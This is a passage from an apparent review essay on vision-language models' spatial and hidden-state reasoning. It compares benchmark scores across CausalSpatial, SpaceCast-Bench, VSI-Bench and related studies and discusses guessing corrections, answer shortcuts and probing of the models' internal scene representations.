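The published score for random guessing, 28.6%, makes GPT-5's 54.2% look better than it is. It includes guesses of "not sure", an option that appears in every question and never earns credit. GPT-5 chose that option less than 2% of the time. Given the mix of question formats, a model that guessed only among the other options would score about 44%. Correcting for that kind of guessing gives GPT-5 a score of (0.542 − 0.436) / (1 − 0.436), or about 0.19, compared with 0.73 for people. Seven of the other 14 models scored below 44%, although some of these chose "not sure" more often.

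The compatibility and trajectory questions all have yes or no answers, so guessing would get half of them right. GPT-5 scored 50.0% on the harder compatibility questions, the same as guessing, though there seem to be only 36 of them. On the harder trajectory task, which is about billiards, GPT-5 did slightly better than people and GPT-5-mini scored 67.9%. The human score seems to come from about 40 questions, so this doesn't show that models are better at billiards, but the task also gives no evidence that models do worse than people.

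Models also did worse than people on a smaller set of real photographs. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B, scored about 25 points lower.

### Showing the model what would happen

CausalSpatial argues that models rely too much on written reasoning, which drifts away from what is in the picture. In one example, a model wrote a fluent explanation that ignored an object directly in a toy car's path. The paper's own test only partly supports this argument. Having models answer first and explain afterwards raised the score of the 30B version of Qwen3-VL from 45.8% to 48.4%, but lowered the 32B version's from 52.2% to 45.2%.

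To address this, they built COW (Causal Object World Model), a system that generates a short video of the movement. A VLM identifies the moving object and its direction, a program calculates its path, and a video generator draws the scene along that path. Qwen3-VL-30B then answered the questions using three frames from the start of the video. Its score rose by 2.4 points on collisions and 2.2 points on trajectories, and fell slightly on occlusion. These changes are small, given that its score on the harder collision questions had a standard deviation of 7.3 points between runs without the video.

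In a further experiment, the builders replaced the generated frames with correct ones that people had checked, so the model could see whether the car hit anything. On collisions, its score rose from 47.0% to 60.6% at level 1 and from 30.2% to 52.1% at level 2, so it had failed to predict many of the outcomes. But people scored 86.8% and 78.6% without seeing what happened next, so the model must also have misread many outcomes it was shown. The small models in SCP-Bench had the same difficulty when they saw the hidden part of a clip.

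### Moving one object in a scanned room

*SpaceCast-Bench*, from October 2026, has results for newer models. Its questions are about 182 scanned rooms, and for most questions no single picture shows all the objects involved. The model receives a series of frames that leads from one group of objects to the other. Some questions are about the room as it is. In others, someone moves or removes one object, or the whole room is rotated around the camera.

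| Model | Room as it is | One object changed | Whole room rotated | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8% | 43.2% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Random guessing | 23.8% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 25.9% |

People scored 87.2% overall. Both models lost more than 20 points when one object changed, a far larger drop than in Hypo3D. Part of it may come from the mix of questions, since the first column includes some easier types. Qwen3.7-Plus's results for particular kinds of question allow a closer comparison:

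| What the question is about | Room as it is | One object moved | Whole room rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction as seen from the camera | 50.8% | 49.8% | 61.2% |
| Direction as seen from an object | 44.2% | 34.4% | 86.7% |
| Compass direction | 68.1% | 55.3% | 51.9% |
| Distance | 59.9% | 42.8% | |

Moving an object hardly affected the model's answers about direction from the camera but reduced its score on distance by 17 points. The results on hidden objects also showed a large drop in the score on questions about what would be visible after an object was removed.

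The models found it easier to predict the effects of rotating the whole room than of moving one object. The designers suggest that a general grasp of the layout is enough for rotation. A simpler explanation is that predicting the result of a rotation doesn't require knowing distances. If the mug is to the right of the laptop and the room turns 90° clockwise, the mug will be nearer the camera than the laptop, however far apart they are. But whether moving one object by a metre takes it past another depends on the gap between them.

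But this doesn't explain the 86.7%. To answer a question about direction from an object in the rotated room, the model has to do everything the unrotated version requires and then apply the rotation, so it shouldn't score twice as high. The two sets of questions probably differ in some other way, such as how easy the wrong options are to rule out. The small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 6.3% on the rotated version, far below chance, which also suggests something odd about these questions. High scores on rotated rooms are therefore doubtful evidence that a model can manipulate a scene internally.

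### Does the rest of the scene move or stay as it should?

Moving one object often moves others, such as a computer mouse on a table. Some questions test this directly by having the model pick every object that would move with a given one. Qwen3.7-Plus got 80.4% of these right and GPT-5.6-Luna got 74.2%, compared with 11.3% for guessing.

Models don't always use this knowledge when the question is about something else. In one example, models were asked where a mouse on a table would be in relation to a bottle if the table were moved. They answered as if the mouse had stayed in place, or gave the direction in which the table had moved. The designers chose this example to illustrate a type of error and don't say how common it is. An easy way to find out would be to ask models whether the object moves with its support before asking each question of this kind.

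Models can also make the opposite error and change things that should stay the same. *SpaceCast-Bench* could test this, because in 277 of its 2,494 questions about changed scenes, the change does not affect the relation being asked about. But it reports no separate score for these questions, and they make up only 11% of the total, so a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still do well. Mao and colleagues' experiment on irrelevant changes therefore remains the best direct evidence, although its models date from 2024. Newer tests may improve on it. *CST-Bench* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) labels the relations that each change should leave alone, and *FlowBench* adds more questions about moving objects in realistic scenes.

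None of these results answers the original question about the laptop, the cable and the mug. SpaceCast-Bench calculates its answers by moving points in a 3D model without simulating physics, and it rejects moves that would make two objects collide. Objects in MindEdit-Bench also change place without pushing anything. CausalSpatial has a physics simulator, but its published examples involve solid things such as toy cars and balls. Predicting what the cable will do requires knowing how it bends and how much slack it has.

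### Helping with the first step or the second

SpaceCast-Bench tested six models with extra information about either the original scene or the changed one. One form of help was a written description of the original scene's 3D structure, which makes the problem much like the nightstand calculation, where the positions are given and the rest is arithmetic. With this description, the two commercial models gained an average of 30.7 points and the two general-purpose open models gained 10.9, while the two models with special spatial training lost 3.3.

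Pictures or videos of the changed scene helped much less, even though they should have made the second step unnecessary. The designers checked the images behind models' wrong answers and found problems such as missing or distorted objects in 80.3% of cases with one image generator and 38.3% with a better one. So with the better generator, models gave most of their wrong answers despite having an acceptable picture.

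Training Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,249 similar questions about other rooms had a larger effect, raising its score from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than that of any model without this training. Its score rose from 32.9% to 83.3% on questions about removing an object, but only from 31.9% to 44.6% on questions about distances after a move. Its average on a selection of questions from six other spatial benchmarks rose from 33.5% to 38.1%, so much of what it learned was specific to this type of question.

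### Comparing the four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model sees | Answer format | Random guessing | Best model without special training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo3D, February 2025 | A labeled map | A word or short phrase | Not reported | GPT-4o, 45.5% | 91.0% |
| *CausalSpatial*, January 2026 | One image | Mostly three options, including "not sure" | 28.6%, or about 44% without "not sure" | GPT-5, 54.2% | 84.5% |
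| MindEdit-Bench, July 2026 | Up to three photographs | 8 to 24 options | 4% to 13% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34.6% | 87.9%, by majority vote |
| *SpaceCast-Bench*, October 2026 | Frames from a scanned room | Mostly three or four options | 25.9% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 58.0% | 87.2% |

All four studies found that people can answer most of these questions and that the best models are at least 29 points behind. They also suggest that much of the difficulty lies in understanding the original scene. GPT-4o failed most of Hypo3D's questions about the original room, models in MindEdit-Bench struggled with depth, and commercial models improved more when given accurate positions in text than when shown pictures of the outcome. The results differ on how much harder it is to answer once something has moved. Scores were about five points lower in Hypo3D and over 20 points lower in SpaceCast-Bench, where the model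 often has to calculate the new position from a given distance.

The percentages don't show which tests are harder, or that models improved from 45.5% in 2025 to 58.0% in 2026, because each benchmark tested different models and the overall scores for MindEdit-Bench and SpaceCast-Bench include many questions in which nothing moves. The number of answer options also affects how often a model can guess correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.9% on MindEdit-Bench's spatial editing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 45.3% on single-object changes in SpaceCast-Bench. After correction for guessing, the first score is higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.25.

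## Could a model score well without making the inference?

A closed laptop with a cable in its side is usually charging. A model that knows this can answer "yes" whenever it is asked whether such a laptop is charging and be right most of the time, without checking where the cable leads. Its score would look like evidence that it can infer hidden states from a layout.

### Four ways to guess

The simplest shortcut is to rely on what rooms usually contain. *ReVSI* asked models for the sizes of objects in videos that were completely black. InternVL3.5-38B scored 48.6 out of 100, compared with 70.2 when shown the rooms. Household objects come in fairly standard sizes, so guessing a typical size often earns credit, even though the test leaves out objects whose sizes hardly vary, such as beds.

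Answer options can also give the answer away. If a builder makes the wrong options by shifting the right number up and down, the right number ends up in the middle. Sun and colleagues found that picking the middle value scored 46.9% on 1,129 numerical questions in STI-Bench, where random guessing would score 20%. The position of the right answer in the list can give it away too. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test in which a model scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

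A model can sometimes answer correctly from the names of the objects alone, as was often the case in Tan and colleagues' test of past actions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CV-Bench, which asks which of two objects is nearer to the camera. Books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the nearer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

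Finally, a model's training data may include the benchmark's scenes or similar ones. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other rooms, written from VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the video, the score rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the model could have made most of that gain by learning which answers the templates tend to produce.

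### What each control rules out

| Control | What a model that uses the layout should do | Shortcut it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the image | Drop to the level of guessing | Answering from the question, the options or general knowledge | Cues in the picture, such as a familiar room |
| Remove or swap the key object | Change its answer | Answering from the rest of the room | Traces left by the editing |
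| Shuffle the options | Keep its answer | Preferring one letter | Options whose values give the answer away |
| Rearrange the same objects | Change its answer when the new arrangement calls for it | Answering from object names | Simple visual cues, such as which object is nearer the middle |
| Use newly captured scenes | Do as well as on older scenes | Remembering particular rooms | General knowledge of rooms |

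MindEdit-Bench shuffles its options and uses newly taken photographs. Comparing multiple-choice with free answers can also help expose cues in the options, though Bang and Song's models scored about the same in both formats.

The easiest control is to withhold the image. On *Lost on Campus* (2026), a spatial benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same from the text alone as random guessing or always giving the most common answer would, so the benchmark passes. The comparison with the most common answer matters because answers are often unbalanced. In one yes/no task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, always giving the more common answer scored 77%, which makes the best model's 90% less impressive.

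Brown and colleagues argue that testing a model without images misses patterns it could learn. They split a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a general benchmark whose builders chose questions that require the image. Judged by those scores alone, the two benchmarks would seem equally sound. After training, the scores were 39.1% and 29.5%, so VSI-Bench's text contained many more usable patterns. The trained scores show what a model could exploit, but models under test don't normally get to train on the answers.

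To reduce the problem, Brown and colleagues wrote filters that removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, such as those about objects of typical size. On the remaining questions, released as VSI-Bench-Debiased, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 48.7 with the video and 32.0 without it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Some shortcuts remain. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

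*ReVSI* replaced the questions in VSI-Bench, and the gains from special training shrank. One model, VST-7B-SFT, beat the model it was built from by 32.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 13.8 on the new questions.

*HumanVQA* (2026) keeps its questions but repeats its analysis of each model using only the questions that the model got wrong without the image. This check is useful for benchmarks already in use because it needs no new images.

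### Taking the object away

*ReVSI* also tested models on counting questions after removing every frame that showed the objects to be counted. The rest of the room stayed in the video, and the correct answer was always zero.

| Model | Correct with the objects' frames removed | Correct with a black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
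| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| VLM3R-7B, trained for spatial questions | 4.1% | 0.2% |

Qwen3-VL-32B scored perfectly when the video was black, but when shown a furnished room, it reported objects that were missing from the room about half the time. A black video makes zero an obvious answer, so this control can miss guesses based on the type of room, such as a bedroom or a kitchen.

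All six models with specialized spatial training scored 8.1% or less. They may have learned never to answer zero, because VSI-Bench's counting questions have no answers below two and most of these models trained on data made in a similar way. If so, they would still be ignoring the video, but their answers would have little to do with beliefs about rooms.

The answer to a hidden-state question was never visible, so the test builder has to remove the evidence for it. If someone erased the laptop's cable from the photograph, a model should become much less confident that the laptop is charging.

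### Does a model need to know where the object is?

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (August 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues studied how models judge relations such as "left of" and "behind". Their 614 photographs come from What'sUp, an older test that shows the same household objects in different arrangements, so a model can't get the answer from the objects' names alone. For a control set, they erased one object from each photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept only pairs in which the model recognized the object in the original and did not report it in the edited version. This excludes cases where the model reports a mug only because mugs are common on tables.

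In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues blanked the visual tokens that covered one object, without changing the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Blanking the same number of random tokens lowered relation accuracy to 95.4%. They conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries.

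The blanked tokens may have helped the model, however, because they mark where the object was. The other object also stayed in view, and if one of two objects is on the right, the other is probably on the left. When Liu and colleagues instead stopped the language model from using the objects' tokens at all, accuracy on the relation fell more than it did with random tokens, which fits the idea that the blanks still carried information.

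A direct test would be to ask the model about the relation in the edited photographs, where the object has been removed without leaving a blank. Liu and colleagues used edited photographs to trace which parts of the network mattered, but they kept only cases in which removing the object made the answer worse. Those cases can't show how often the model still answers correctly without the object.

The evidence also comes mostly from one model, because LLaVA-1.5-7B was already guessing before any tokens were blanked. It scored 24.8% on the four-option relation questions, where chance is 25%, so blanking tokens could not meaningfully lower its score. Both model families are old, and the questions are about visible relations rather than hidden states.

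### A matched pair for the laptop

The strongest control for a hidden-state question is a pair of photographs in which only the arrangement differs and the answer changes. Suppose a laptop and a lamp are on a desk near a single wall socket. In the first photograph, the laptop's cable runs to the socket and the lamp's plug lies on the floor. In the second, the two plugs are swapped. For each photograph, the model is asked whether the laptop is charging.

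Several details matter:

- The two cables and plugs should look alike, so that the model has to follow each cable instead of recognizing a charger.
- The lamp should be off and the laptop closed, with no charging light in view.
- The laptop's battery should be half empty, so that it charges whenever it has power, and its own log should supply the answer key.
- Across many pairs, the laptop should be nearer to the socket in half of them. Otherwise nearness becomes a new shortcut.

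A model should get credit only if it answers correctly for both photographs, as in Ukai and colleagues' test, so that always answering "yes" earns none. If the model gives probabilities, the difference between its two answers shows how much the arrangement affected them, so a model that gives 70% for both photographs has not used the arrangement.

A third photograph could move only a mug. The answer should stay the same, as in Mao and colleagues' questions about irrelevant changes.

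### When a guess is a fair inference

Knowing what rooms usually contain is a legitimate part of inferring hidden states. It supplies the prior in Bayes' rule, and without it nobody could infer that there is probably a socket behind the desk. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) treats this knowledge as useful in itself and examines whether a language model can give a probability distribution over an object's possible locations. For example, a robot looking for a mug should try the kitchen before the bathroom.

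From this point of view, some of the errors in *ReVSI*'s edited videos are reasonable. The editing removed only the frames showing the objects, which were still in the real rooms. A model that reported two nightstands in a bedroom could therefore have been right about the room but marked wrong. People always answered zero, so they took the question to be about what the video showed. A robot's owner might prefer the answer "probably two, but I haven't seen them". This reasoning doesn't excuse a model that counts two nightstands in a black video.

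The prior becomes a fault when the layout contradicts it and the model doesn't change its answer. Suppose 70% of laptops with a cable are charging, but this laptop's cable seems to end in a plug on the floor. If people would see that in 1% of the scenes with a charging laptop (perhaps because a second cable is out of view) and in 50% of the others, the probability of charging is

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.045, or about 4%.

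These figures are invented, but a model that still said 70% would clearly be ignoring the plug.

Debiasing can therefore go too far. Removing refrigerators of typical height makes sense in a test of measurement. But a test of hidden states that left out every typical room would penalize good common sense, and training on it could teach a model that sockets are rarely behind desks. A better test would include both typical and unusual rooms and report separate scores for scenes where the layout supports the usual answer, contradicts it, or gives no evidence either way.

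### Keeping the layout without the picture

In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues built SiT-Bench (January 2026) by replacing images with written descriptions that keep the information, including distances, angles and directions. A high score therefore doesn't indicate a shortcut, provided that the description doesn't state the answer. They used DeepSeek-R1 to remove questions whose descriptions stated the answer or lacked necessary facts, and people reviewed the remaining 3,892.

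| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the camera or an object moved | 92.8% | 83.0% | 50% |
| What someone would see from another position | 72.7% | 71.2% | about 25% |
| Mental rotation | 45.0% | 68.0% | 25% |
| Counting objects across overlapping views | 38.9% | 73.4% | 25% |
| What a robot's action would lead to | 27.0% | 55.0% | about 25% |
| All tasks | 59.5% | 74.4% | 27.3% |

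Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, did at least as well as people on two tasks when it was given the positions in words, so weak vision may explain many errors on similar questions about pictures. The other tasks didn't use images either, yet it did much worse than people on them. It was barely above guessing on the effects of a robot's action, the task closest to a counterfactual question.

These failures may come partly from the descriptions, which AI models wrote. People scored 55% on the robot task, which suggests that some descriptions lack details or are hard to follow. But missing information is unlikely to be the whole problem, because letting models reason at length usually helped. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's overall score from 45.9% to 51.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 37.9% to 45.0%.

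Guo and colleagues also found that models trained on images did better on these texts than related language models. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 42.1%, about four percentage points more than Qwen3-8B. They suggest that training on images improves a model's understanding of spatial language. That is plausible, but such models usually differ in other ways too.

### Right once or right every time

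A model can also get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four close versions. The versions differ in details such as names, wording or visual layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they estimated how often a model would be right on one try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each version in a family four times.

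| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, spatial questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 9.2% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when a family passed only if all 16 tries were correct. Some drop is inevitable under that rule. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly over its tries, it would have passed only 70% of the families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It passed 92.4%, so it must have failed the same few questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between runs. A robot's designer would want to know which kind of error to expect, but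 a single run isn't enough to tell them apart.

Scores can also depend on which version of a problem is used. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined. A benchmark with only one of the four versions could have made this problem look hard or solved, depending on which one it included.

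Most scores for hidden states, activities and changes come from one version of each question, and many come from one run. Suppose a model gets 60% of such questions right, and each question is then asked in four versions. If the model fails on the same scenes in every version, it would get all four versions right for 60% of the questions. If its errors on the four versions are unrelated, it would do so for only 13% (0.6<sup>4</sup>). In *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others, so the true figure may be closer to 13%. But its questions are much simpler, and nobody has run the same test on inferences from layout.

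There is also no comparable human score for the 86%. People answered one version of each question once and were right 90.8% of the time, so they might do worse than the best models if they had to be right 16 times. The questions are not a fair sample of everyday tasks either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge gave nearly the same figure. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on all 16 tries only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, compared with 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step text tasks. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar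 version of the problem or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that made this one different. A model that says a laptop is charging when its plug is on the floor may be making the same mistake, or it may not have seen the plug.

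## Where does the inference break down, and what repairs it?

If a cable would move the mug when someone slides the laptop away, a model could wrongly say the mug would stay still for four reasons. It may have missed the evidence, failed to represent the scene in 3D, formed a 3D representation but not used it, or lacked the knowledge of cables needed to answer. Each fault would produce different experimental results.

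| Fault | On the desk | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the evidence | The model misses the cable | It fails direct questions about what is visible |
| Not holding a 3D picture | It sees the cable but not whether it passes in front of the mug or behind it | Researchers can't find depth or orientation in its internal activity, or its answers about one scene contradict each other |
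| Holding the picture but not using it | It says the cable loops round the mug, then says the mug would stay still | It answers the direct question and fails the one that depends on it, until the prompt repeats the fact |
| Lacking knowledge of the world | It doesn't know that a tightening cable pushes what it touches | It fails even with a full description of the scene, until the prompt states the general rule |

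Researchers often can't identify the fault from a repair alone. A prompt that says the cable loops round the mug would help a model that missed the cable, one that misjudged its depth, and one that saw it correctly but ignored it. Researchers also need to ask the model directly about what it sees. Gu and colleagues' control questions did this for one visible element at a time, and most models recognized the element but still failed the main task.

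### Looking for a 3D picture inside the model

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a fact about a scene from the numbers inside a VLM. If the probe works on new scenes, those numbers contain information about that fact. The VLM may still not use this information, because researchers trained the probe to extract it by supplying the right answers, and the VLM may never have learned to do so.

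In May 2026, Wang and Gao trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B for *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, using synthetic videos of colored shapes on a floor. The probes identified an object's shape every time and its color, one of eight, 51% of the time. They predicted its position along one side of the floor less accurately than always guessing the average would. The probes had some success with a second coordinate, which is the height of an object's center according to the paper's description of the scenes. Wang and Gao interpret this coordinate as depth, but it depends only on the object's size, because every object rests on the floor.

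The model did represent some of the scene's layout. Wang and Gao averaged its representations of each kind of object, such as a red cube, over many random scenes. The average mostly keeps what red cubes have in common across scenes. When they removed these averages from the representations in a particular scene, a rough map of the objects' positions appeared in the model's middle layers.

Wang and Gao also tested how color affects the answers. In 50 scenes, they shuffled either the objects' colors or their positions and kept the other fixed. On questions about distance, such as whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube, the model's answer changed in 41.0% of cases after the recoloring and in 48.6% after the move. Because recoloring leaves every object in place, they conclude that the model relies on color where it should use the layout.

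But the questions name the objects by color. Suppose three cubes stand in a row, with the purple cube one metre from the magenta one and the cyan cube two metres beyond the purple one. The purple cube is closer to the magenta one. If the cubes are recolored purple, cyan and magenta, in that order, the cyan cube is closer to the magenta one, so a perfect model would change its answer too. When all the shapes are alike, recoloring the objects produces the same picture as moving them. When the shapes differ, recoloring may leave no magenta cube to ask about. The two similar rates are therefore weak evidence that color misleads the model.

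Their other questions, about left, right, front and behind, are more revealing. Shuffling the positions should change the correct answer roughly half the time, yet the model changed its answer in only 7.3% of cases, so it was apparently giving much the same answers whatever the layout.

*SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) is a much broader study, covering 18 open-weight models and simulated tabletop scenes. It used probes to look for three kinds of fact: where objects are, which way an object or a part of it faces, and whether one block would fit into another. The table shows the accuracy of the probes and of the models' own answers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

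| | Probe | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 84 to 94 | 51 |
| Orientation | 49 to 58 | 15 |
| Fit between two blocks | About 20 near the image, 4 by the time the model answers | 0 |

The models have hardly any internal picture of how the blocks fit together. They hold much more information about position than their answers reflect, but they answered from the flat image instead. When one cube was above another and also appeared higher in the image, they answered 90.0% of the questions correctly. When the image was misleading, they got only 34.8% right, although the probes still read the true relation at least 81% of the time.

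These results also count against Maheshwari and colleagues' suggestion that merging visual tokens makes spatial information inaccessible, because the probes could decode position and orientation after the merge.

Yang and colleagues then described a change to an object in words and used a probe to check whether the model's internal representation of the scene changed to match. Because the probe might simply respond to the description, they subtracted the rate at which it showed the same change when the text described a change to a different object. After this subtraction, the representation had updated by the time the model answered in 27.6% of scenes for a described movement, but in only 4.7% for a described rotation.

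The models seemed to detect that an object had turned but not determine which way it now faced. When the prompt stated the object's original orientation, accuracy rose by 50.7 points for half turns but fell by 3.3 points for quarter turns, as if the models treated every rotation as a half turn.

Yang and colleagues edited this internal picture to test whether the answers depend on it. Changing the part that encodes "above" to "below" switched the answer about 37 percentage points more often than a random edit of the same size. For an object's orientation, the effect was about 15 points, and it fell to 5 after a described rotation. So the models use the encoded position, at least in part, but mostly lose track of orientation once something turns.

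Probing requires access to a model's internals, so it can't show whether the best commercial models have the same weakness. On 48 robot planning tasks that need this kind of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 54.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0%. The open-weight models averaged 9.4% when they chose one action at a time.

### Stating a fact but failing to build on it

In October 2026, Zhang and Lu (*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*) tested models for knowledge they have but don't use, without looking inside the models. They made three separate requests about the same scene. If a picture showed five chairs, for example, they would ask the model how many there are, how many there would be after two stated changes, and then the second question again with the number five given in the prompt.

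They ran 160 such sequences on three sizes of Qwen3.5. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the wrong final answers came after the model had reported the starting number correctly.

| Model | Starting number correct | Final number correct | Final number correct when given the start | Wrong final answers despite a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.0% | 27.5% | 64.4% | 64 of 116 |
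| 9B | 62.5% | 35.0% | 100.0% | 50 of 104 |
| 27B | 60.0% | 58.8% | 100.0% | 11 of 66 |

The two smaller models often had the right number but failed to use it. The largest model rarely made this mistake, and most of its remaining errors came from misreading the picture. Its larger size seems to have helped only with using available facts, since it was no better than the others at counting what was in the picture.

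Zhang and Lu switched off the models' reasoning mode, so a model had to count and calculate in one step. This may explain part of the gap. If so, letting the model write down the count before calculating should close much of it.

The gap did not shrink with model size in a smaller test about relations, such as whether a cabinet is behind a plant. The 27B model reported the original relation correctly in 41 of 47 scenes, but after a described change of coordinates it was right in only 4. A score this low suggests a systematic mistake, such as reporting the visible relation and ignoring the change. When Zhang and Lu gave the model the original relation as the starting point, it got all 47 right. When they included the same word in the prompt but marked it as irrelevant, it got 14 right. The model therefore needed the prompt to present the relation as the starting point, not just to contain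 the word.

They also removed the picture and gave the models the starting number and the changes as symbols. The two larger models then made no mistakes and the smallest scored 87.5%, so not knowing the rules can't explain their failures. No other study in this section comes as close to testing for missing knowledge, but the rules for adding and removing chairs are much simpler than the knowledge of what a snagged cable does or why someone would leave a drink half finished.

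### The same scene from another side

*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a model given one view of a scene can say how pairs of objects would be arranged for an observer on another side. The model receives either the image, a text list of the objects with their 2D bounding boxes, or that list plus a scene graph of the relations in the original view.

| Input | Synthetic scenes | Real rooms |
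|---|---|---|
| Image | 78.1 | 68.9 |
| Text with 2D boxes | 84.9 | 74.7 |
| Text with 2D boxes and relations | 83.4 | 77.6 |

These are average F1 scores for five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Replacing the image with text helped, so some errors came from misreading the image. Many errors remained even when the prompt contained the original relations.

Some of those questions need more than a list of relations. After an eighth of a turn, whether a chair is still to the left of a table depends on how far apart they are in each direction. After a quarter turn, those distances don't matter, because whatever was on the left is now in front or behind, depending on which way the observer walked. Yet quarter turns were the hardest for the models. Of their errors on these, 73.8% to 82.1% matched the original view or its exact opposite, compared with 4.4% to 7.9% for answers that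 were equally wrong in another way. Yang and colleagues found a similar mistake with rotating objects, where models treated a quarter turn as a half turn.

Vellamcheti and colleagues also put up to 20 scenes into one prompt, each with its own questions. The average score over all three kinds of input fell from 82.1 to 61.3 on synthetic scenes and from 73.7 to 53.9 on real ones. Length alone did not cause the drop, because on a matched set of 15 scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5 in the crowded prompt and 88.3 when meaningless text of the same length replaced the other scenes. In another control, the other scenes stayed in the prompt, but the questions were simple ones about their objects. The two models tested answered 93.0% and 95.5% of these correctly. They could still find a fact about the right scene in a crowded prompt, so their difficulty was in drawing inferences from the scene. This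 could matter for a robot that keeps many rooms in memory.

The human baseline comes from only three people, who answered questions about three scenes of each type. They scored 84.9 and 81.8, while the models averaged 79.9 and 70.7 on the same images.

### Giving the model a list of objects

If a model's main fault is misjudging where things are, accurate positions should repair most of its errors. Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, tried this in November 2026 without training any model. Their software builds a list of a room's contents as follows:

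1. One program works out the 3D position of the visible surfaces from ordinary video frames.
2. Another outlines objects in each frame, using a vocabulary of 157 household items and up to 60 more names from automatic captions.
3. The software combines the outlines with the 3D positions, merges different views of the same object, and fits a box around each one.
4. The VLM receives the video and a text list with each object's name, center and size in metres.

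The software builds the list before anyone asks a question, so the list can't be biased toward the objects in the question. Kocour and colleagues compared this list with a perfect one taken from VSI-Bench's 3D annotations.

| Model | Video alone | With the detected list | With the perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.6% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 74.7% | 95.5% |
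| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 69.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.2% | 61.8% | 70.7% |

The perfect list of positions closed 87% of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score and a perfect score, so most of its errors on visible layout came from not having the right positions. The same list closed only 20% of the gap for Qwen3-VL-32B, so this model also has trouble using positions given in the prompt. The two models may need different repairs even when they give the same wrong answer.

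The perfect list probably makes the case look a little too strong. VSI-Bench's answer key comes from the same annotations, and *ReVSI* found many errors in that key. A model that copies a wrong size from the list gets credit for it.

GPT-6 Astra was asked to write its own list of objects and their positions. It listed about 120 objects per room, but its answers with this list were no more accurate than its answers from the video alone. If the model had inferred the correct positions but failed to use them, writing them down should have helped, as it did when Zhang and Lu stated the starting point. More likely, the model had misjudged the positions and copied those errors into the list.

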